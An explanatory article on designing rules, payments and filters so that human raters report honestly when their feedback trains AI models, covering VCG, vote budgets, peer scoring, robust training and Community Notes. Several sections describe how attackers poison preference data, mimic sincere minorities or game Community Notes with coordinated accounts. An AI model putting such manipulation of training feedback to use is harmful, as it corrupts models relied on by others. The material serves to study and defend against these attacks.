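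Charging people for protection they need only because they are outnumbered may seem unfair, even at a discount. The developer can avoid this by giving rater 3 a grant of 1 whatever they report. Rater 3 then pays nothing overall if B wins, and keeps the grant as compensation if A wins. Honesty is still the best strategy, but the developer has to fund the grant. Passing rater 3's payment on to the other two raters would give them a reason to lie. If they claimed 1.4 each, they would still lose by 2.8 to 3, but they would raise rater 3's price from 1 to 1.4 and collect the extra 0.4.

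Unequal wealth is harder to deal with. VCG measures how much people will pay, and a poor rater may be unable to pay much for something they badly need. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends the theory to a class of preferences in which money can matter more to some people than to others. There too, under some further conditions, payments can induce honest reports only if the rule maximises a weighted total of willingness to pay. A developer can give a poorer group a larger fixed weight, but can't base the weight on what its members say about their needs.

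VCG is also weak against raters who lie together. If raters 1 and 2 both claim 10, A wins by 20 to 3. Neither pays anything, because A would still win by 10 to 3 if either rater's claim were removed. One person with two accounts could do the same.

### Why no payment can support a maximin rule

In 1979, the economist Kevin Roberts proved that payments can make honesty the best strategy only for rules much like the one above. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, set out the conditions:

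- There are at least three options but not infinitely many, and each of them wins under some set of reports.
- Each person's value for each option can be any number at all.
- Each person's utility is their value for the result minus what they pay.
- The rule doesn't use chance, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the others report.

Any such rule must pick the option a with the highest value of

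w₁v₁(a) + w₂v₂(a) + … + wₙvₙ(a) + c(a)

Here vᵢ(a) is person i's value for option a, wᵢ is a fixed weight, and c(a) is the option's fixed head start. No weight can be negative, and at least one must be above zero. A developer can therefore use payments to support extra weight for a known minority or a head start for cautious answers, but not a maximin rule or weights that grow with dissent.

Kleine Buening and colleagues' example against MaxMin-RLHF shows why. With honest reports, the rule picked output a, although rater 1 would have gained 1/4 from output b. If rater 1 had cared half as much about detail, they would have gained only 1/8 from b, but the rule would have picked b because they would have looked worst off.

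Suppose the developer charges extra for b. The charge can depend on rater 1's report only through the output, because otherwise rater 1 would choose whichever report gets that output at the lowest charge. If rater 1 gains 1/8 from b, the charge must be at most 1/8, or they would lie to get a. If rater 1 gains 1/4, the charge must be at least 1/4, or they would lie to get b. No charge can meet both conditions. Letting the model mix the two outputs doesn't help, because the best maximin mixture is entirely b in the first case and entirely a in the second.

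Roberts's theorem doesn't hold when there are only two options, as Marchant and Mishra note in *The characterization of affine maximizers when there are only two alternatives*. A simple majority vote, for example, is strategyproof without payments. The theorem also doesn't apply to random dictatorship, because that method uses chance.

Capping the values that raters can report doesn't make a maximin rule work with payments either. Mishra and Sen prove that, even with a cap, a rule that treats all options alike must maximise a weighted total to work with payments. A maximin rule treats all options alike but doesn't maximise a weighted total. They also describe a rule for two people and three options that works with payments without maximising a weighted total when all values lie between 0 and 1, but it treats the options differently.

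### Payments in model training

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies VCG to groups that share one model, such as the departments of a company. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, and pays the provider. Training maximises the members' total reward, minus a penalty for drifting from the original model.

They prove that without payments, a group can gain by lying whenever it likes some outputs more than others and puts at least some value on every output. Under their payment rule, a group does best by reporting both its preferences and its size honestly. Each group pays the difference between how well the other groups would do under a model trained without that group and how well they do under the actual model, counting the drift penalty in both cases.

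With the usual drift penalty, this charge has a simple form. It equals the penalty for drifting from the model trained without the group to the model trained with it. Suppose a group with one member values one answer at 1 and the only other answer at 0. Without the group, the model would give each answer half the time. If the penalty has a strength of 1, the results are:

| Members claimed | Preferred answer given | True value to the group | Payment | Value minus payment |
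|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 (true) | 73% | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.38 |

A group that claims to have four members gets a better model, but the higher charge outweighs the gain. Small amounts of influence cost little. Moving the model from 50% to 51% costs 0.0002, and moving it from 50% to 52% costs about four times as much.

Sun and colleagues tested the payment with the language model Llama-2 7B and simulated groups, such as one that wanted harmless answers and one that wanted funny ones. A group got a model it liked better by overstating its size or reporting more extreme preferences. Once they included the payment, honesty was best in every case. If errors in training distort each reported reward by at most ε, a group can gain at most 2ε per member by lying.

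Calculating the exact charges requires training one extra model per group, with that group left out, so ten groups require ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which takes little computation but weakens the guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early preserves the guarantee, but the provider may sometimes have to pay a group.

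Training also rarely finds the best possible model, and VCG no longer guarantees honesty if the chosen result isn't the best one. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) solves this problem for companies that want a chatbot to mention their products. Advertisers pay the platform and report how much they value possible replies. The paper's system, MOSAIC, generates several candidate replies and picks one at random, favouring replies that the advertisers value and that the original model was likely to give. Payments are based on how the system actually chooses, not on an ideal choice, so honesty is the best strategy even with few candidates. In tests with two advertisers, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the ideal.

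Soumalias and colleagues also point out that someone who stays out of such a market can end up worse off than if it didn't exist. In an ordinary auction, a person who doesn't bid gets nothing and pays nothing. But if several groups pay to shape a shared model, the result still affects a community that can't afford to take part. In the advertising system, users' interests count only through the penalty for departing from the original model.

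*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to individual raters, who report a probability for each answer instead of choosing one. One rule it considers takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one rater gives A 60% and B 40%, while everyone else gives A 20% and B 80%. The lowest figures are 20% for A and 40% for B, so A ends up with 33%. If the lone rater instead reports 87% for A and 13% for B, A ends up with the 60% this rater wanted, however many other raters there are.

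To prevent such lies, Park and colleagues propose charging each rater for how much their report moves the result away from the other raters' opinions. They prove that, with this charge, raters do best by reporting honestly if the rule picks the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports, for a suitable measure of distance. They suggest that a government could collect the charge as a tax, or an AI company could deduct it from a rater's pay.

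Pay cuts would work badly with employees who have no personal stake in the model. The proof assumes that raters care how close the result is to their own opinion. An employee who cares only about pay would copy the opinion they expect from the others, because a report that doesn't change the result incurs no charge. The scheme would then hide the dissent that the developer wanted to learn about.

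These schemes ask participants to put numbers on their preferences. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) shows that VCG can also work with simple comparisons like those in RLHF. In its main example, an electricity grid operator pays households to use power at different times. Households say which of two arrangements they prefer, and the operator uses the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate each arrangement's cost to them.

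Landolt and colleagues prove that the most a household can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of comparisons it makes. This limit is similar to the one for Kleine Buening and colleagues' median method, but here the estimated strength of preferences affects the result. The proof assumes that costs are simple sums of known features and that the operator knows how consistently each household chooses. Landolt and colleagues tested the method on a simulated electricity market, not on a language model.

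### Giving accurate raters more influence

A developer can also reward raters with influence instead of money. In the system that Hao and Duan (2024) propose in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, raters report how likely it is that one answer is better than another. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of their reports, then observes which answer customers actually prefer. After each round, every rater's weight changes as follows:

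new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The error is the gap between the rater's report and the customers' choice, which is coded as 1 or 0. The parameter α sets how fast the weights change. Hao and Duan prove that a rater gets the most total weight over time by reporting honestly. As the number of rounds grows, the system's average squared error becomes no worse than that of the best single rater.

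The proof assumes that each rater treats their own preference as the best forecast of what customers will prefer, but members of a minority often know that it isn't. Suppose customers prefer A 80% of the time. A rater who reports 80% has an average squared error of 0.16, while one who reports their own view of 20% has an error of 0.52. With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. By the last round, the dissenter has about 1% as much weight as the rater who agrees with the customers. A dissenter who wants to keep their weight has to report a prediction of the majority's choice instead of their own preference.

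The rule therefore makes sense when raters are making forecasts, but not when the developer wants to know the raters' own preferences. A developer could reduce the problem by comparing each rater's forecasts with the choices of customers from the community the rater represents.

The proof also assumes that raters want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues think it more realistic that raters care about the final policy. Such a rater could build up weight with accurate reports, then exaggerate in the last round, when losing weight no longer matters.

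### Limited votes instead of money

Vote budgets avoid the problem of unequal wealth by giving everyone the same amount to spend. Under storable votes, people vote on a series of yes-or-no proposals. Each person has one regular vote per proposal and a few bonus votes to use whenever they like.

*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example in which 55 people want to pass three proposals and 45 want to reject them. Each majority member has stakes of 3, 2 and 1 in the three proposals, and each minority member has stakes of 1, 2 and 3. The totals in the table are these stakes multiplied by the size of each group. Suppose everyone has two bonus votes under storable votes and uses both on the proposal they care about most.

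Quadratic voting is another kind of vote budget. People use credits to vote, and casting n votes on one proposal takes n² credits. With 14 credits, each majority member can cast 3, 2 and 1 votes on the three proposals, using 9 + 4 + 1 credits, and each minority member can cast 1, 2 and 3.

| Proposal | Total stakes | Majority voting | Storable votes | Quadratic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 to 45 | 55 to 45 | 165 to 45 | 165 to 45 |
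| 2 | 110 to 90 | 55 to 45 | 55 to 45 | 110 to 90 |
| 3 | 55 to 135 | 55 to 45 | 55 to 135 | 55 to 135 |

Majority voting passes all three proposals, although the minority has more at stake in the third. Both vote budgets let the minority defeat that proposal.

When each extra vote on a proposal costs more than the last, people have a reason to spread their votes in proportion to their stakes. If all votes cost the same, someone who thinks each vote is equally likely to matter on every proposal would spend the whole budget on the one they care about most. The charges in model training rise similarly, so twice the influence costs about four times as much when the influence is small.

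Neither system is strategyproof. On a yes-or-no proposal, people can't gain by voting for the side they oppose, but they can gain by misstating how much they care. Someone who expects an easy win will save their votes for a closer contest. In the example, the majority could save its bonus votes for the third proposal and win it by 165 to 135. But if the minority saw this coming, it could use its own bonus votes to win the second proposal by 135 to 55.

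People cope with this complexity fairly well in the laboratory. In experiments by Casella and colleagues, minorities won about as often as the theory predicted, and the total payoff for both groups fell little, if at all. Participants often didn't cast the theoretically best number of votes, but they consistently cast more when they had more at stake. Minority members made fewer mistakes than majority members, who were likely to win anyway.

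*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) used survey answers from student elections to estimate the effect of a single bonus vote. When the minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15–30% chance of winning at least one contest. When it did win, there was an 85–95% chance that total welfare rose. The effect was smaller and less predictable when both sides felt equally strongly. A vote budget can also give minorities more reason to vote. *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* (Casella, Guo and Jiang, 2021) reports a laboratory experiment in which voting was costly. Letting people put several votes on one candidate increased the minority's turnout relative to the majority's, as well as its share of seats.

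A budget shows which questions matter most to each person, but not who cares more overall. If every minority member's stakes in the example doubled, each would still have 14 credits and cast the same votes. The minority would lose the second proposal, even though its total stake would be 180 against the majority's 110. But equal budgets also mean that nobody gains by claiming that everything matters ten times as much to them.

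Quadratic voting is especially vulnerable to collusion. One person casting ten votes on a question uses 100 credits, but two people can cast five each using 50 credits in total. A person with several accounts can split votes in the same way, and an organised group can trade favours across questions. Whoever writes the questions can also weaken a minority by splitting one topic into three similar questions, which forces the minority to divide its votes.

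Jackson and Sonnenschein developed a more general way of linking decisions in 2007. Suppose raters answer 100 questions, and the developer knows that people typically feel strongly about 20 of them. Each rater then marks exactly 20 answers as strong preferences. To exaggerate on one question, a rater has to give up a strong mark on another. As the number of questions grows, the results approach what the developer could achieve by knowing everyone's true preferences. Casella and colleagues note that storable votes are easier to design but don't generally reach this ideal.

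The method depends on knowing how often people feel strongly. If members of a minority really care deeply about 40 of the 100 questions, a limit of 20 treats half of their honest strong answers as exaggerations. The developer could give them a higher limit, but would have to base it on something other than their own answers.

### Paying for honest opinions

Peer scoring pays raters by comparing their answers with other people's, which is useful when no answer is objectively correct. Rawat (2026) covers it in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* as a way to pay for RLHF feedback. Paying raters only for agreement would punish dissent, so researchers have looked for better scores.

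The Bayesian truth serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks raters for their own opinion and for a prediction of how many others will share it. Raters earn more when their opinion turns out to be more common than people predicted:

score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and raters also earn something for accurate predictions. Suppose every rater predicts that 15% will call an answer offensive, but 30% do. Those raters each score log(0.30/0.15), or 0.69, while the other 70% each score log(0.70/0.85), or −0.19, so the minority earns more in this case.

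The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who finds the answer offensive expects more people to agree than others would predict, so they expect to score well by saying so. But honesty is only an equilibrium, meaning it is the best strategy when the group is large, the others are honest, and everyone starts from the same background beliefs. Raters could also report how strongly they feel by choosing between "mildly offensive" and "very offensive", but people with equally strong feelings may choose different labels. A rule based on average welfare requires a common scale for those feelings, which the serum can't provide.

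Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use a score that makes honesty the best strategy whatever the others do, under some assumptions. They tested it on language models that judged whether answers were correct, not on human raters. The score divides the questions into two halves and compares two judges on each half:

(both say good × both say bad) − (only the first says good × only the second says good)

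The pay is the product of the results from the two halves. Suppose each half has ten questions, and the judges agree that five answers are good and five are bad. Each half gives 25, so the pay is 625. A judge who always says "good" earns nothing, so empty agreement isn't rewarded. But a judge who lies by reversing every answer earns the same 625 as an honest judge, because each half then gives −25 and the product is positive.

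It can also penalise honest dissent. If two judges disagree on two questions in each half, one in each direction, each half gives 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, and the pay falls from 625 to 225. The proof assumes that a judge's own opinion is their only information about what the other will say, but a human rater who knows the majority's views could earn the full 625 by copying them. Comparing raters with others from their own community would reduce the incentive to copy, but the developer would need to know which community each rater belongs to.

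Peer scoring also does not account for raters' interest in the model. A rater who would lose $5 in pay by lying will still lie if the resulting change in the model is worth $10 to them, or if an organisation offers to cover the loss. Paid annotators with no stake in the result are therefore easier to keep honest with peer scoring than the invited representatives of a community.

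## How can a system tell a sincere minority from a manipulator?

Rules and payments that make lying unprofitable don't stop saboteurs, or raters paid by an organised campaign. A developer might therefore try to find and discard the false reports, but sincere members of a minority also give reports that differ from everyone else's.

Suppose 90 of 100 raters say they prefer answer A and 10 say they prefer B. The 10 may be sincere, or an organisation may have recruited them and told them what to say. The developer receives the same 100 reports in both cases, so any procedure that uses only the reports must treat the recruits like a real minority.

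*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that attackers can manipulate a system by imitating an honest participant. The paper studies systems in which many computers, each with its own data, train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. In the "mimic" attack, the malicious computers all copy one honest computer's updates. The server can't filter out the copies without also filtering out the original, and the copies give that computer's data too much influence. Fake accounts could copy a real dissenter's ratings in the same way.

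### What robust training does with outliers

Robust training methods limit the damage from false data, usually by giving less influence to data that fits the rest badly. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) let an attacker change up to a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way. Their method fits a reward model, keeps the 1 − ε of comparisons that fit it best, refits the model to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. They prove that the resulting policy is close to the best one when ε is small. If the comparisons cover every kind of behaviour well, the loss grows almost in proportion to ε. With weaker coverage it grows faster at first, in proportion to √ε or even ε^(1/4).

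The proof assumes that all the honest comparisons come from a single reward function. A small example shows what happens when honest raters disagree. Each of 100 raters compares A with B once and picks the answer they prefer, while attackers always pick B. The model then produces each answer with its fitted probability, and the table shows how often it produces B.

| Raters | Share of honest raters who prefer B | No trimming | Trim 10% | Trim 20% |
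|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 prefer A, 10 prefer B | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 prefer A, 10 attackers | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 80 prefer A, 10 prefer B, 10 attackers | 11% | 20% | 11% | 0% |

Trimming 10% gives the right result whenever there are ten attackers, even if they hide among sincere supporters of B. If there are no attackers, it removes the minority. A developer who trims 20% to be safe removes the sincere 10% along with the attackers. The first two rows produce identical data, so the developer can't tell from the reports how much to trim.

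*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reduces the influence of outliers instead of deleting them. It adds a separate correction to the score gap in each comparison, which can account for a choice that the reward model rates as unlikely, and penalizes each unit of correction by λ. In standard training, a comparison that the model gets badly wrong pulls on the scores with a strength close to 1. The corrections cap this strength at λ for every comparison.

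This still disadvantages a minority. Suppose 90 raters pick A, 10 pick B, and λ is 0.1. The 10 votes for B have a total strength of 10 × 0.1 = 1. The 90 votes for A balance them when the model gives B a probability of 1/90, so B's share falls from 10% to about 1%. Ramesh and colleagues' group weights have the opposite effect, since they increase the influence of groups whose choices the model gets wrong.

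Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method can learn as accurately as it would from clean data, provided the number of corrupted comparisons grows more slowly than the dataset. A minority that supplies 10% of a small dataset would usually supply 10% of a large one too, so its answers don't meet this condition. The paper nevertheless lists "personal bias" among the causes of incorrect labels.

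On two real datasets, the method flagged 1.2% of comparisons between chatbot replies and 10.8% of comparisons between summaries. Models trained with it produced replies that beat the starting model's 64% of the time, up from 60% with ordinary direct preference optimisation, and summaries that did so 62% of the time, up from 58%. Another language model, Claude 3, judged the outputs. Its choices matched the flagged labels less often than the others, which suggests that many flagged labels were mistakes, but its choices would also differ from those of sincere people with unusual tastes.

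### Why more data doesn't remove the error

Suppose 90 raters want a caution level of 0 and 10 report 1. The average among sincere raters is 0.1 if the ten are sincere and 0 if they are attackers. Any level the developer picks will be wrong by at least 0.05 in one of these cases. Asking more questions doesn't help if the attackers keep answering as a sincere minority would. If the ten had reported 0.5, the unavoidable error would be half as large. An attacker who passes as sincere can therefore do more damage when sincere raters' views can vary more widely.

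Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, prove a general version of this for computers that train a shared model. Part of the error shrinks as training continues, and the rest never does. The permanent part is at least of the order of

ζ × √(ρδ)

Here ζ measures how much the honest participants differ, δ is the share of participants who may be malicious, and ρ depends on the method of combining updates. Doubling ζ or quadrupling δ doubles this minimum. If honest participants are all alike, the minimum is zero. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) makes the related point that no meaningful guarantee is possible without some limit on how much honest participants differ.

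Robust methods can also do harm when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model to recognise handwritten digits. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different computers held different digits. In a separate test, all the digits were equally common, but 5 of 25 computers copied an honest one. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Method | Rare digits, no attackers | Equal digits, 5 of 25 copying |
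|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 91.5% |

Krum uses the single update that is closest to its neighbours. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Models trained with these two methods or the coordinate-wise median learned mostly the two or three most common digits, so they did worse than models trained with no defence. Centred clipping, which keeps every update but limits how far each one can move the result from a starting estimate, did much better. For a developer who wants to hear from minorities, capping each rater's influence is therefore a safer starting point than deleting outliers.

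Karimireddy and colleagues also suggest averaging small random batches of updates before applying a robust method. Rare data then affect many of the batches and are harder to mistake for outliers. However, each attacker contaminates a whole batch.

### Filtering raters who contradict themselves

A developer could judge raters by whether their own answers are consistent instead of whether they agree with the majority. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater whose inconsistency no minority value explains. The rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a chatbot's greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

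Their filter uses a broader measure. In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 raters scored how harmful it would be to answer various requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each theme, they divided the variance of a rater's scores by the variance expected from the same number of that rater's scores picked at random. A low ratio means the rater gave similar scores to requests on that theme.

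The more consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points higher on average, so removing the other half makes the group stricter as well as more consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters and took each panel's majority verdict. Compared with panels drawn from all raters, panels of only consistent raters reached a different verdict on 17 requests, and panels of only inconsistent raters did so on 11. The 18.6% of flipped verdicts mentioned earlier may combine these two counts, in which case filtering alone has a smaller effect. They leave open whether filtering produces better models.

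They found that demographics, politics and psychological traits barely predict who is inconsistent, so the filter doesn't seem to single out an identifiable group, but it can remove a point of view. Someone who thinks some questions about drugs are dangerous and others harmless will give more varied answers within that theme than someone who condemns them all, and the ratio can count this variation as inconsistency.

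The filter also misses strategic raters. An exaggerator who always picks A looks more reliable than an honest rater who picks it 73% of the time.

### Weighting raters by a trusted signal

Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, propose checking raters against facts or rules that the developer already trusts, which they call axioms. Raters score what the system does, and on a random sample of occasions the system compares each score with the trusted value:

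new weight = old weight × exp(−η × size of the error)

The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1, and η sets how fast they change. In one test, a simulated agent moves around a grid containing lava, which carries a penalty of 50 points. Eight in ten raters report a penalty of only 1. With η at 0.5, a single check cuts each false rater's weight to less than a billionth of an honest rater's.

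The same eight raters also praised a worthless "candy" square. Averages and medians of the ratings led the agent to the candy because the false raters were in the majority. A standard method that estimates reliability from agreement among raters failed in a related test for the same reason. Ghasemi and Crowley's method recovered the intended behaviour even though 80% of the raters were false, which no method based on consensus could do.

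In this test, though, the raters who lied about the candy also lied about the lava. If they had told the truth about the lava, the safety check would have missed them. The theorem on strategic liars avoids this problem by assuming that the trusted value is an unbiased estimate of the true reward. Under that assumption, a rater who wants to keep their influence can have a bias of at most twice the typical error in the checks. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, the settings list the true reward itself as the trusted signal.

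Contested values have no such signal. For the festival joke, a developer could adopt the axiom that jokes about religion are harmful, and raters 1 and 2 would lose their weight, or the axiom that good jokes should be sharp, and rater 3 would. Either way, the developer has settled the disagreement before asking anyone. Hao and Duan's weighting by agreement with customers also settles it in advance, in the majority's favour.

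Trusted checks are more useful for questions on which all sides should agree, such as whether a summary matches its source. They can catch careless raters and crude saboteurs, but not a strategic rater who lies only on questions that have no check.

### Requiring agreement across opposed groups

Another approach gives little weight to support that comes from only one side. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, lets users propose short corrections to misleading posts. Contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note publicly only if contributors who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta uses a similar algorithm.

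The algorithm explains each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a constant for the whole system and iᵤ is how lenient the rater is. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, each a single number that usually corresponds to political orientation. The remaining term, iₙ, is the support for the note that leniency and shared viewpoint can't explain. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, and a note normally needs an iₙ above 0.40.

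Suppose 100 equally lenient raters rate a note. The 90 with a viewpoint of 1 find it helpful, and the 10 with a viewpoint of −1 don't. If μ is 0.17 and we ignore the penalty that keeps the estimates small, the ratings fit exactly with fₙ = 0.5 and iₙ = 0.33. That iₙ is too low for X to show the note, although 90% of raters like it. If the ten also found it helpful, iₙ would be 0.83. The sizes of the two groups don't affect these estimates, so they would be the same with 50 raters on each side.

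This gives a minority a veto but no share of the outcome, because a note that only the minority likes also fails. Only groups on opposite sides of the single dimension the algorithm has found get this veto. People who need answers formatted for a screen reader hold every political view, so they would have no veto of their own.

The rule is also easier to satisfy than it appears. In the example, two more accounts that look like members of the minority and rate the note helpful would raise iₙ to 0.41. X separately guards against this by requiring at least four helpful ratings from each side. But the algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint from past ratings, which raters choose themselves.

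### How many raters it takes to manipulate Community Notes

In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied groups that fake agreement between opposing sides. Coordinated accounts first build rating histories that place them on different sides, then all support the same note. In simulations on X's public data, 100 such accounts could spread across most of the range of viewpoints.

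The researchers then estimated how many extra ratings each recent note would need to pass the threshold. The estimated ranges depend on how extreme the accounts' viewpoints can be.

| Notes with a score (iₙ) below | Share that fewer than ten ratings could push over 0.40 |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated not helpful) | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5–1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0–10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2–31.6% |

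A small group can therefore promote many borderline notes but can't rescue one that people on both sides have clearly rejected. Selvam and colleagues also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. If a note's supporters all have similar views, a "not helpful" rating from someone further to their side can make the note look less partisan. The rule can therefore reward raters for reporting the opposite of what they think.

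Blocking notes on a large scale takes more people. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published algorithm on simulated data with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, the algorithm published no truly helpful notes, even though these raters didn't coordinate.

A group that attacked only one side's notes began to have an effect when it made up about 5% of raters. At about 20%, it blocked all the helpful notes it targeted and had almost no effect on the other side's. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes mainly by their viewpoint, the share of raters needed to block 90% of the targeted notes fell to as little as 5%.

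The algorithm Truong and colleagues tested includes a filter that removes raters who agree with the final verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked while bad raters were rare. When they made up about 12% of raters, they changed enough verdicts to look accurate, and the filter stopped removing them.

Even without bad raters, a rule that demands broad agreement left at least 40% of helpful notes unpublished in most of the simulations. These simulations leave out several of X's other defences, so they don't show how many raters it would take to block notes on the live site. One of those defences looks for accounts that often rate the same notes in similar ways. This can expose a coordinated group that reuses its accounts, but members of a sincere minority may also rate the same notes alike.

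### Checking who the raters are

If a developer can't distinguish a minority from its imitators by their reports, the developer needs information about the people who sent them. This is true even under strategyproof rules, which assume one report per person. Under random dictatorship with 100 raters, someone who opens nine extra accounts raises their chance of deciding the outcome from 1% to about 9%. If all ten accounts falsely claim to belong to a group whose members count double, the chance rises to about 17%.

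Verification makes extra accounts more expensive. X requires contributors to have a phone number from a trusted carrier, which Selvam and colleagues price at about $3 a month. They estimate that ten accounts and ten ratings would cost an attacker $30.50. Stricter checks would cost attackers more but would also exclude some legitimate contributors. A phone number also doesn't show whether its owner belongs to a particular religion. Proof of religion could endanger the person if it leaked, so those who most need protection may be the least willing to provide it.

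Random selection requires no such proof. If the developer invites 1% of accounts at random, an attacker needs about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of places, which raises the cost from about $30 to about $3,000. Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, developed a version of this idea that X now uses. Anyone can still rate any note, but the system also calculates a separate score from only the ratings it requested from contributors. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't show the note.

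A random sample can distinguish a minority from its imitators even when their reports are identical, because it measures how many users belong to each group. If 10% of a million users hold a view, a random panel of 1,000 will contain about 100 of them. If there are only ten fake accounts among the million, the panel will almost certainly include none. The sample can't show whether the people in it mean what they say, so the developer still needs a rule that doesn't reward them for exaggerating.

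Small panels can miss small minorities. A group that makes up 5% of the population has no member on a random panel of 20 about 36% of the time. Quotas solve this by reserving places or a fixed share of influence for the group, but the developer then has to ask who belongs to it.

False claims affect quotas and extra weights differently. Suppose a population of 1,000 includes a minority of 50, and 50 outsiders pretend to belong to it. The developer either gives each minority member double weight or reserves a quota of 10% of the total influence for the group.

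| | Real minority's influence, honest | After false claims | The 50 outsiders' influence, honest | After false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member counts double | 9.5% | 9.1% | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Group has a fixed 10% | 10% | 5% | 4.7% | 5% |

With double weights, the outsiders nearly double their influence, mostly by taking it from the rest of the population. They gain almost nothing when the minority has a fixed share, but they take half of the minority's influence. A fixed share therefore discourages people who only want more say, but it lets a group's opponents speak in its name. A community organisation could vouch for members so that the developer needn't hold their personal details, but it would then decide who counts as a member.
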